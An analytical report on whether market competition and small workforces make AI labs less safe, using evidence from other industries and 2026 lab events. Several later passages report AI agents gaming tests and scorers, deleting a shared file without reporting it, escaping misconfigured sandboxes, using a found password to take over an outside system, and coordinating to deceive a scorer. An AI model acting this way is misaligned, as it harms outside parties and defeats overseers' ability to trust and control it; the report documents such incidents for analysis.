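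State enforcement did not remove the incentive, although New York checked garages almost 7,000 times in 2010 and revoked 66 licenses. A tougher standard doesn't necessarily help either. Pierce and Snyder, in *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, found that when a state tightened its emissions limits, more than half of the cars newly at risk of failing passed immediately. Manufacturers can cheat as well. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes devices that changed how a Volkswagen ran when they detected a likely test. The researchers it features combined data on actual emissions, prices and competing models, and concluded that fierce competition leads to more cheating.

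### Credit ratings

A credit-rating agency judges how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. Investors rely on the rating, but the borrower usually chooses and pays the agency. Moody's and S&P dominated the business until a third agency, Fitch, grew large enough to compete with them. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) finds that as competition from Fitch increased, Moody's and S&P's ratings rose, matched the interest rates that investors demanded less closely, and became worse at predicting which borrowers would default.

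*Reputation and competition* (2009), an early draft, explains this through reputation. An agency whose ratings prove worthless loses its future business, and that business is worth less if more agencies share it. Competition therefore leaves the agency less to lose by taking the risk, as with a bank's franchise value.

The decline in how well ratings predicted default is stronger evidence that the agencies became lenient than the rise in ratings, which could also have happened because borrowers became safer. But Fitch did not enter industries at random. It may have grown fastest in industries where ratings would have become less accurate anyway, so the evidence of causation is weaker than in the English hospital reforms.

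Competition Policy International's *Looking at Credit Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens* quotes a complaint that accurate ratings have few supporters, because borrowers want high ratings and investors who already own a bond don't want to see it downgraded. If so, investors may be a weak check on ratings, even though they lose money when a rating is wrong.

### Auditors whom AI labs choose and pay

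An outside auditor could tell customers, insurers and governments what they cannot see for themselves. But if the lab chooses and pays the auditor, the auditor is in much the same position as a New York garage or a credit-rating agency. It gains future work by being lenient, and a lab that dislikes its conclusions can hire another auditor.

Concentration among the labs would make it harder for auditors to be strict. A garage with 2,000 customers loses very little if it fails one car and the owner goes elsewhere. An auditor whose only clients are three AI labs of equal size would lose a third of its income if one left. Concentration among auditors has the opposite effect, because a lab with nowhere else to go can't threaten to leave. Auditors would therefore have the most freedom to be strict in a market with many labs and few auditors, and the least in one with few labs and many auditors.

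An audit that the lab pays for can still be useful. New York's stricter test for newer cars almost eliminated the effect of competition because it gave mechanics less room to influence the result, even though drivers still chose and paid the garages. AI labs could agree in advance which tests an auditor will run and let it publish the results without their approval. Or a regulator could assign auditors to labs and pay them from a common fund. Either change would have to cover the choice of tests, because an auditor can report honestly on a test that is too easy.

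Across these markets, competition tends to raise quality if the people choosing the product want that quality and can see a measure of it, and if whoever produces the measure gains nothing from a flattering result. If there is no measure, as with heart-attack care in the 1990s, firms have a reason to sacrifice quality in order to compete. If the measure comes from someone who needs the firm's business, competition can corrupt the measure. The English reform of 2006 came closest to meeting these conditions, but even there, hospitals also needed to earn something from each extra patient for competition to raise quality.

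Customers can judge the quality of AI models for some purposes. They can test how often a model makes mistakes in their own work, and they want it to make fewer. But few can test whether a model would help someone attack a power grid, and even fewer would pay more for one that wouldn't.

### Competition in the laboratory

Hospitals and garages with many rivals differ from those with few in ways that researchers can't fully measure. In experiments, researchers avoid this problem by choosing at random who has to compete. Participants can typically earn more by lying or by leaving less for somebody else, and some of them make this choice while competing with another person.

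Single experiments on whether competition affects moral behavior have produced conflicting results, so Huber, Dreber and colleagues (*Competition and moral behavior*, 2023) asked many research teams to each design their own test. They chose 45 of the 95 designs at random and ran them online with 18,123 people. On average, competition made people behave slightly less morally.

Results varied across designs by far more than chance would explain. The spread of true effects between designs was about 1.6 times the typical sampling error of a single experiment. With about 400 people in each design, half of them competing, the sampling error would be about 0.1 standard deviations, so the spread of true effects would be about 0.16 standard deviations. If the average harm were also 0.1 standard deviations, competition would improve behavior in about a quarter of the designs. A researcher who ran only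 one design could therefore get a sound result and still draw the wrong general conclusion.

These experiments are decent evidence that competition by itself does not make people much less moral. They don't contradict the larger effects in some real markets, because they last a few minutes, involve small sums, and put nobody's job at risk. A garage owner who refuses to cheat may have to close, leaving only the lenient garages. Competition can therefore make an industry worse by changing which firms survive, even if it changes no individual's behavior.

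Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment on an AI race, in which players copied their opponents' unsafe choices, is closer to an AI lab's situation but tests a narrower question. Every player had an opponent, and the groups differed in how large the risk could become, so the results don't show how the players would have behaved without a rival. The game also had no customers. Researchers could test the effect of hidden quality by adding a buyer who chooses between the two developers, and telling only some buyers which developer had been careful.

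## What a small workforce changes inside a lab

Suppose two AI labs have the same revenue, cash, rivals and leaders, but one has 5,000 employees and the other has 20,000. Both would lose the same sales from a delay and the same future profits from an accident. Any difference in how carefully they behave would have to come from inside the labs. It could depend on how many people at each lab do safety work, how many know about a problem, how much its leaders fear losing employees, and how much of those employees' work AI can do.

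No researcher has found such a pair. Companies with few employees for their sales often have market power too, as superstar firms do, so a simple comparison of companies would mix the effects of the two. Separating these effects is still useful because a lab with money can change its headcount within a year or two but has little control over how many rivals it has.

### Fewer people to do the checks

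If fewer workers make any business less safe, they should do so in nursing homes, where care consists mostly of people's time. *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2024) studies American nursing homes bought by private equity firms, which buy companies to raise their profits and usually sell them again. These homes took healthier patients, so a simple comparison of death rates would understate any harm from the change in ownership. Because patients tend to choose a home near where they live, the researchers use distance to separate the effect of the home from the health of the people it admits. They find that private equity ownership raised patients' death rate by 11%. Nurse staffing and compliance with care standards also fell, and both declines help to explain the deaths.

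Better Care Playbook summarizes an earlier draft that covers more than 12,400 for-profit homes, including 1,674 that private equity firms bought between 2000 and 2017. In that version, staffing hours fell by 3%, deaths rose by 10%, and the bill for each stay rose by 19%. Patients were 50% more likely to get antipsychotic drugs, which doctors generally avoid giving to older adults.

If the lost hours explained all the deaths, each 1% cut in staffing would have raised the death rate by more than 3%. More likely, the new owners made several harmful changes at once. The study is good evidence about owners who put profit first and cut staff as part of that, but it can't show what a small staff does under other owners. The reason AI labs have few employees is also different. Anthropic, for example, has been hiring quickly, but its revenue has grown even faster.

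Twitter, which Elon Musk bought in October 2022 and later renamed X, made much deeper cuts. By Musk's account, its staff fell from just under 8,000 to about 1,500 within six months. The service kept running, with some outages, but safety work deteriorated more clearly. X told Australia's online safety regulator that it had cut its trust and safety staff, including contractors, by 30%, and the engineers among them by 80%. It took 20% longer than before to respond to reports of hateful posts and 75% longer for reports of hateful direct messages. Hickey and colleagues (2025), in *X under Musk's leadership*, found that the weekly rate of hate speech was about 50% higher after the purchase than in the months before it.

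One would expect a smaller team to respond more slowly. The rise in hate speech is weaker evidence of the effect of staffing, because Musk also relaxed the site's rules and restored thousands of banned accounts. X's figures also show that total headcount is a poor guide to the number of people working on safety. The company lost about four-fifths of its employees, but its safety workforce shrank by less than a third, partly because the safety figure includes contractors. An AI lab that pays outside firms to test its models likewise has more people working on safety than its headcount suggests.

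### Fewer witnesses

Managers can ignore a problem that a safety team finds, and outsiders may then learn about it only if somebody who knows is willing to tell them. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined all reported frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004 and found that detection did not rely on investors, auditors and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). According to a 2007 draft, employees revealed 19% of the frauds, industry regulators 16%, auditors 14% and the SEC 6%.

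A simple formula shows why numbers might matter. If *n* employees know about a problem, and each would report it with probability *p* whatever the others do, the chance that at least one reports it is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

| Employees who know | Chance of a report if *p* is 1% | Chance of a report if *p* is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 40% |
| 50 | 39% | 92% |
| 300 | 95% | almost 100% |

With these invented numbers, a lab that reduces the number of people who know from 300 to 50 cuts the chance of exposure from 95% to 39%. But if each of those 50 people were five times as likely to report, the chance would rise above 90%. The formula probably exaggerates the effect of more people knowing, since people may be less willing to speak when they think somebody else will. It also counts only the people who know, who may be a small part of the workforce. A lab with 20,000 employees that keeps its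 strongest models secret from most of them could have fewer witnesses than a lab with 5,000 that shares information freely.

Employees' willingness to report wrongdoing seems to depend heavily on what happens to those who do. Dyck and colleagues report that in 82% of cases with a named employee, the whistleblower alleged that the company had fired them, pushed them out or changed their duties. Employees exposed 41% of frauds in health care and 14% in other industries. In health care, they can often sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money it recovers, but the industry differs in other ways too, so the gap may overstate the effect of these rewards. The study covers only frauds that came to light at companies with more than $750 million in assets, so it can't show whether small workforces keep secrets better.

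A lab that skips a safety test may break no law, unlike one that commits fraud. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protection was insufficient because it focuses on illegal activity, and many of the risks they worried about were not yet regulated.

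California has since filled part of this gap. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, bars developers of the most capable models from punishing certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The protection applies even if the lab has broken no law, and covers reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities or managers with power to investigate. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and, each month, tell anyone who reports through it what they have done about the report. The European Union's general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

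The California protection applies to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer or salesperson who notices the same danger has to rely on older laws, most of which apply only if the employee suspects a violation. If a lab hands much of its safety testing to AI, this part of the law may cover few of its employees. The act also offers no reward for reporting, unlike the law used in the health care cases.

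A stock market listing gives employees another route for reporting safety concerns. US law protects employees of listed companies who report that their employer has misled investors, and the SEC can pay a whistleblower 10% to 30% of the penalties in a large case. Anthropic described its safety practices to investors when it sold them shares, so an employee who knew the description was false might now have a securities case as well as a safety complaint. This route would not help an employee whose lab had disclosed that it was taking a serious risk.

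### The threat to leave

When a company has few employees and rivals want to hire them, the employees can pressure it by threatening to leave. OpenAI's staff did this in November 2023, after the board of the nonprofit, which controlled the company, fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, for not being "consistently candid" with the board. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter saying they might move to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had fired him left.

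The episode shows how much power a small, scarce workforce can have. OpenAI's main assets at the time were its models and the people who knew how to improve them, and a board that lost nearly all those people would have had little left to govern. The episode does not show that employees use this power for caution, since they sided with the chief executive against a board whose legal duty was to humanity and not to investors. But they were not opposing safety by signing the letter either, since a law firm that later reviewed the dismissal concluded that it had not arisen from concerns about product safety.

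In 2024 the threat came from safety researchers and was much weaker. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's team working on how to control future AI systems smarter than people, resigned in May. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get enough compute. OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Miles Brundage, who led a team advising on OpenAI's readiness for very powerful AI, left in October, and the company disbanded that team too.

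The difference was partly due to numbers. A company can't replace 700 people in a week, but it can carry on without a dozen, especially if their work doesn't bring in revenue. When a safety researcher resigns, the lab also has one fewer person to object from inside. The researcher's skill can still be used elsewhere, as when Leike went on to lead similar work at Anthropic, but it moves from a lab that may need it more to one that may need it less. Resignations therefore do most for safety at the original lab when they inform outsiders, or when its managers expect more people to follow.

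### Shares and dissent

The OpenAI staff who signed the letter had a financial motive as well as loyalty. Investors had been about to buy employees' shares at a company valuation of around $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt.

If an employee owns $10 million in shares and postponing a release for safety tests would lower the share price by 4%, the delay would cost the employee $400,000. If releasing without the tests adds a 2% chance of an accident that would make the shares worthless, the employee's expected loss from that risk is $200,000, so the employee gains financially from an early release. If the added chance is 10%, the expected loss is $1 million, and the employee gains from waiting. Shares give employees the same financial incentives as other owners. Employees with shares therefore have a financial reason to object to risks to the company's survival, but not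 to harm that falls entirely on outsiders.

Shares also affect whether an employee can afford to criticize the company. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI's exit documents allowed it to take back shares that departing employees had already earned if they refused to promise never to criticize it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had resigned over safety, refused to sign although he believed he was giving up about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the terms after the report and said it had never taken back anyone's shares. But an unknown number of employees had already signed, and most people would find it hard to refuse as Kokotajlo did.

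Shares that an employee can freely sell have the opposite effect, because someone with several million dollars doesn't need the job. Anthropic completed its IPO in November 2026, and *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that its shares closed at $88.91 on November 20, above the offer price of $83. As its employees become able to sell, many will be rich enough to resign over a disagreement. They will also be able to resign for any other reason, so the lab may lose experienced safety staff even when nothing is wrong.

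### What Anthropic's employees can vote on

A vote would let employees object without leaving. Anthropic's employees other than the co-founders are to receive Class E stock, which has no claim on profits and, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1*, carries a vote "only on certain limited matters". *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) describes these matters as specified protections. Class E stock carries no vote in board elections, and a vote on a few governance matters is very different from a right to hold back a model.

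Most employees at Anthropic have little say in choosing its directors. According to Zinner, the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven, and the general shareholder vote elects the other three. The trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic. In the general vote, a company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single Class F share with 50.1% of the votes (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Employees who own ordinary shares can vote too, but the founders can outvote all the ordinary shares combined. If a majority of the founders can't agree on how to use the Class F share, its votes split in the same proportions as those of the ordinary shares. The founders lose the share if the number of them in the arrangement stays below three for 90 days.

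Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as allowing the founders to overrule the trust if the employees join them. If so, the employees have a real check on the founders, who can't overrule the trust without them. But employees can use their vote only to accept or refuse what the founders want, and when the founders and the trust disagree, most employees will own shares whose value depends on the outcome. At OpenAI in 2023, the chief executive and the staff prevailed over directors with no financial stake by threatening to wreck the company, whereas a similar alliance at Anthropic could overrule the trust by voting.

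### Safety research without hiring

A lab with too few people may be able to use AI for some of its safety work. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested this on ten kinds of bad behavior, including deception, flattery and giving in to users who try to get around a model's restrictions. Five AI agents worked in parallel on each problem for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it on a small open model for about half an hour, and used the results to choose its next attempt.

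Three to five tests measured each behavior, and the agents scored zero if results on any test did not improve. This discouraged methods that only taught a model to pass a single test. The researchers also rejected methods that made the model significantly less capable. The best methods reduced all ten behaviors, including on a test the agents had never seen, and also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

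Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people with experience in AI safety for ideas on seven of the ten problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favored the agents, because the people had up to eight hours to write a proposal but could not test and revise it, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results.

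Even so, the agents cost far less per hour than people. Running one agent cost about $4 an hour, not counting the chips that trained the models, so five agents cost $960 for 48 hours. The researchers paid people $150 an hour, or $1,200 for a full eight hours on one proposal. For problems that it can measure, a lab can therefore replace a good deal of skilled labor with money and compute.

The agents also needed monitoring. Chen and colleagues detected cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, or about 38. Some agents resubmitted the same method to get a better score by chance, some built training data that imitated the tests, and others hid a step that broke the rules. Another AI reviewed the agents' code before each run, so a lab would not necessarily need many people to monitor them. But somebody has to decide which rules matter and check that the reviewer works.

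Most of these agents' success depended on tests that people had already designed. Much safety research has no such test, and a researcher has to judge in advance which projects are worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured this judgment in AI models by showing them 92 pairs of research proposals and comparing their choices with those of experienced safety researchers. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for another human expert.

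With so few pairs, each model's score could be off by about 10 percentage points, so even the best result is barely distinguishable from guessing. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. Baig and colleagues kept only pairs on which the human judges were confident and gave clearly different scores, so the test covers the easier comparisons. A reader of the forum post about *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The reader estimated that the people spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and said the models could not search the web.

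*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated research could produce a convincing case that a system is safe while containing errors that neither the people nor the agents spot, even if no agent was trying to deceive anyone. A lab with few experts and thousands of AI agents doing research would produce far more results than its experts could check, so it might become more confident in its systems without making them safer.

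### Teams of agents in which nobody is responsible

AI agents can also do the routine checking that a lab would otherwise hire people for, but adding agents does not necessarily add checks. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of nine, a manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. In one task, each had to write a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Under the instructions, the program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient at or below $1,000.

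The agents had to choose between safety and cost. Treatment cost $4,000, sending a patient home cost $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Even a program that caught 27 of them and treated nobody else would cost $1,445 per patient. The teams usually chose less safety. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. With the two least capable models, the gap was 5 points or less.

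On average across models, a single agent caught 24 percentage points more cases than a team. Srinivasan and colleagues explain this gap mainly by diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice that it missed patients or try to fix it. After the researchers accounted for these three behaviors, the gap shrank to 4 points.

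More supervision did not reliably help, even when every programmer had its own reviewer. Putting one agent in charge of the whole program's safety, with power to change any of the code, and having the manager write down the safety requirements before work began worked best. On the sepsis task, this combination brought the teams back to the level of a single agent for every model.

The pattern was less clear on a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap there, at 3 points, against 12 to 17 points for the other models, and diffusion of responsibility explained less of it. A lab therefore can't use tests of one agent, or a team's record on another task, to predict how safely the team will work. All the models came from Anthropic. The researchers also chose tasks on which earlier work had found teams to be less safe, so the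 gaps may be larger than in ordinary use.

The study also suggests how a lab that replaces people with AI could make up for some of the witnesses it loses. The researchers had a model read every agent's full record in each run and mark where the agent had ignored a problem or passed it on, which no employer could do with human staff. An outside investigator could use the same method, but only if the lab kept the records and handed them over.

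### What more hiring would change

If the lab with 5,000 employees hired another 15,000, it could read more incident reports, answer complaints faster and test more products by hand. It would also have more potential witnesses, provided it told the new employees what was going on. However, contractors can do the extra work, and legal protection or rewards for witnesses can partly make up for having fewer of them.

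A larger workforce could strengthen or weaken the staff's bargaining power. Each researcher would be easier to replace, but a larger group could do more damage by leaving together. Headcount matters less to the staff's influence than how scarce their skills are, whether they can sell their shares and what they want.

Research on measurable problems depends increasingly on money and compute, which the largest labs can get more easily than they can hire experienced staff. Deciding what to measure still takes people with good judgment, but a lab may need dozens of them rather than thousands. Hiring more people also doesn't settle who can stop a release. A lab could give its head of safety the power to hold back a model without hiring anyone, and adding 15,000 people would not necessarily make it more cautious.

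## What AI labs spend on safety and what they do when it costs them

The large AI labs don't publish their staff lists or budgets in a usable form, so most of the evidence about how much they invest in safety is indirect. It comes from outside ratings, tests of the labs' models, and the occasions when a lab delayed something valuable or went back on a promise.

### Safety staff, compute and budgets

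None of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI publishes a yearly safety budget or the share of its compute that it uses for safety work. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), an assessment of nine AI companies, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute surveyed each company on how many full-time technical staff its safety research teams had. Z.ai, a Chinese lab, reported at least ten people, who work on immediate product safety. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind gave no numbers, though the first three named their teams. xAI did not answer the survey, and the index found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team.

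Some of the few headcounts of safety staff come from former employees. Daniel Kokotajlo, the researcher who refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, told Fortune in August 2024 that about 30 people at the company had been working on AGI safety and that about 16 remained. His count excluded people working on other kinds of safety, such as filtering harmful requests.

To publish the share of its resources that goes to safety, a lab would have to decide what counts as safety work. Suppose a lab has 5,000 employees. Sixty of them study how to keep control of future models, 240 test models for misuse or build filters, and 300 protect the company's systems or make its products more reliable. Safety staff are 1.2%, 6% or 12% of the workforce, depending on which groups the lab counts. Compute is harder to divide because the training that teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests often teaches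 it to follow ordinary instructions as well, so a lab could count all of that training as safety work or none of it.

In July 2023, OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over the next four years, to controlling AI systems smarter than people. It gave the work to Sutskever and Leike's team, which it dissolved ten months later. Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team, that the team had never received close to 20% and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. OpenAI then said that the promise had always covered safety work across the company. It has not published figures that would show whether that work received the promised share.

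The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it referred only to the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Suppose a lab has secured 100 units and keeps the same promise by using 20 of them for safety, spread evenly over four years at 5 units a year. If its total use triples each year, from 30 units in the first year to 810 in the fourth, safety's share falls from 17% to 0.6%.

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, has committed a larger sum, $25 billion, to curing disease and "AI resilience", which includes independent testing and safety research. OpenAI did not specify in its survey answer how much will go to each. The foundation promised in March 2026 to invest at least $1 billion within a year. That money could pay for valuable safety work, but it doesn't show how much OpenAI itself gives up for safety when it develops a model.

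### Ratings and cheating tests

For its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute asked seven experts to grade the companies on evidence collected up to June 3. The table gives some of the grades for the five labs.

| Lab | Overall | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Governance | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B− | B− | B | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C | C+ | C | D+ |
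| Google DeepMind | C | C | C | C− | D |
| Meta | D+ | D− | C− | D+ | F |
| xAI | F | F | D | F | F |

Meta and Google earn far more than Anthropic or OpenAI but rank below both, so the grades do not follow profits. Anthropic also ranked first in the previous edition, in late 2025, when OpenAI had much higher revenue. Anthropic therefore led in safety grades before it led in sales, so its recent commercial success cannot be the original cause of that lead.

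Every lab's lowest or joint-lowest rating is for existential safety, which covers plans and research for preventing AI from causing human extinction or a similar catastrophe. This pattern is weak evidence that labs neglect harms that fall mainly on outsiders, because the experts may have applied a tougher standard to a harder problem.

The index measures what labs disclose and promise as well as what they do. It gives labs credit for answering the institute's own survey and for endorsing a 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organized. eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the scores don't certify how safely a model performs in use.

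Tests of the models themselves avoid some of these problems. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the program that scores their work. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

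| Model | Lab | Share of runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

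The two labs with the highest AI revenue made the seven models that cheated least. Their revenue may have paid for better training, but better behavior may also have increased their revenue, since businesses have good reason to buy agents that don't delete other people's files. Market position cannot explain differences between models from the same lab, which have the same money and rivals behind them. Gemini 3.8 Flash, for example, cheated nearly eight times as often as Gemini 4 Neon.

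Small differences in the table may be due to chance. The test has 25 scenarios, and Faisal gives a plausible range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5. The ranking also depends on the hazard being tested. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions for an agent in a web page or document.

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government research body, found a different ranking in July 2026. It ran each model 475 times on cybersecurity tasks and counted any action outside the rules as cheating. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 12.6% of runs and Claude 4.7 Opus in 9.1%. That gap is about 1.7 standard errors, so it may be due to chance. The institute also tested older models on different tasks, so OpenAI's better result in December doesn't prove that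 its models improved.

The AI Security Institute attributes much of the variation in how much models cheat to the details of their training, "and not just raw capability", according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. If so, a lab can reduce cheating without making its models less capable. Asking the models about their cheating is not a reliable check, because the institute found that they described it as wrong less than half the time.

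Customers suffer directly when an agent cheats, so these tests mostly measure safety that labs can sell. They are weaker evidence of how much a lab would sacrifice to protect people who will never be its customers.

### Delays that cost time or sales

A decision to wait can be more informative than a budget if the lab lost something by waiting. For example, Anthropic disclosed in its IPO filing that it postponed the main training of a new model by more than a month to better protect the model's weights from theft, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026).

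The cost of this delay is unknown. Radar Digital's *Anthropic files for IPO and discloses delay in AI training* (2026) notes that Anthropic did not identify the model, say when the delay happened or say whether it postponed a release. Without the date, outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic was ahead of its rivals or behind them. A lab short of chips could also have used the idle ones to serve customers, which might have raised its revenue for a month.

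Better security helps the public, since a thief could remove a stolen model's safeguards. It also protects Anthropic's most valuable property. If a theft would reduce the value of a $1 trillion company by 5%, a month of work that lowers the chance of theft by two percentage points is worth $1 billion to its owners. Anthropic said it aimed in part to protect its intellectual property, so an ordinary profit-seeking company might have made the same choice.

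Anthropic also suspended some cybersecurity tests and temporarily halted the training environments it considered riskiest after four of its models got into outside computer systems during safety tests. The tests were supposed to have no internet connection but were misconfigured, and the unauthorized sessions lasted between 10 and 34 hours. One model found a stored password and used it to take control of another organization's system. The incidents exposed Anthropic to lawsuits and embarrassment, so it had self-interested reasons to stop.

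OpenAI made a more visible sacrifice in September 2026, when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorized to do.

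OpenAI was behind Anthropic in revenue and was making large losses. In race models, a lab in this position would be tempted to release anyway. But OpenAI's revenue was growing quickly, which may have reduced the pressure to do so. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, perhaps a month after the planned release of the shelved model it replaced. If the shelved model would have raised revenue by 10%, a month's delay cost OpenAI about $330 million, or 3% of its adjusted loss for the third quarter.

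The actual cost was probably lower, because OpenAI had other products to sell. At the end of October it released GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheaper model, at half its previous price for developers, according to Radar Digital. Customers would also have disliked an agent that deceived them or exceeded its instructions. A release that went badly could have led to a much longer interruption, because the government had recently shown that it might intervene. In June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 within days of its release, and the Future of Life Institute reports that similar restrictions later applied to an OpenAI model.

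OpenAI also paused training twice. In July, its agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Faisal, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages while they looked for ways to deceive the test's scoring program. On August 18, four weeks after confirming its involvement, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, the part of training that rewards a model for good results (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...*, 2026).

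The second pause lasted from September 20 to October 1 and covered the training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models. A research model had gained limited access to the internet. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says that frontier training now has no live internet connection and that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. It now requires a safety review before moving a model from research to staff use, and another before release. It acknowledges that stricter requirements are slowing its releases.

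The 11-day pause cost OpenAI about $120 million if it delayed a model that would have raised revenue by 10%. OpenAI could easily afford that, but 11 days might matter much more if the company thought it was in a close race for a winner-take-most market. The decision to pause suggests that OpenAI either didn't think it was in such a race or considered the danger serious enough to wait anyway. It had also suffered a public failure two months earlier, and another escape might have driven away customers and led the government to intervene. Like Microsoft in 2002, OpenAI tightened its security after outsiders had seen the problem.

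Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon cost it sales more directly. The company refused to let the US military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and in February 2026 President Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. OpenAI, which was then the larger company, reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within days. Nolan reports that Anthropic has warned investors the dispute may lead other customers to postpone purchases or demand additional guarantees.

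The refusal may also have brought in business. Claude rose to the top of Apple's US app chart in the following days, and many AI researchers share the company's objections to such uses. But these benefits were hard to predict, and the risk of losing the government as a customer was obvious. Among decisions whose facts are public, this is the clearest case of a lab accepting a commercial loss for the sake of people who don't buy its products. The Future of Life Institute still criticizes Anthropic for other military work.

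Cautious labs also risk government hostility, which most race models leave out. In its IPO filing, Anthropic warns of "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" because of its position on safety, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*. Market power gives a lab little protection against this and may even make it a more attractive target.

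These cases show that labs with strong rivals sometimes wait, but not how often, because a lab has little reason to announce that it considered a delay and decided against one. Most of the known delays also followed a problem that threatened the lab itself.

### Promises that depend on rivals

A lab can promise to stop at a certain level of danger without yet knowing how much stopping will cost. Several labs made such promises and have since weakened them. The Future of Life Institute names Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, and says that some of them now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interprets this as a sign that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have replaced it.

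Anthropic's promises are in its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023. The 2025 version required specified safeguards once a model reached a given level of dangerous ability, and required Anthropic to pause if it could not provide them. Under an exception in a footnote, Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer reached that level, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. It would then publicly acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

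In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this policy with version 3.0, which no longer commits it to pause on its own. The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Time magazine reported that Anthropic still promises to delay development if its leaders think both that it is ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

This resembles the strategy of the cautious leader in race models, who can use a lead to be safer. But the promise applies only if Anthropic judges itself to be ahead, and it has reasons to judge otherwise. By August 2026 it was the largest AI lab by revenue, yet in its October filing it told investors that it might lose to its rivals if it didn't speed up its own research. A lab that leads in revenue can sincerely believe that it is behind in research, or that its lead is too short to use.

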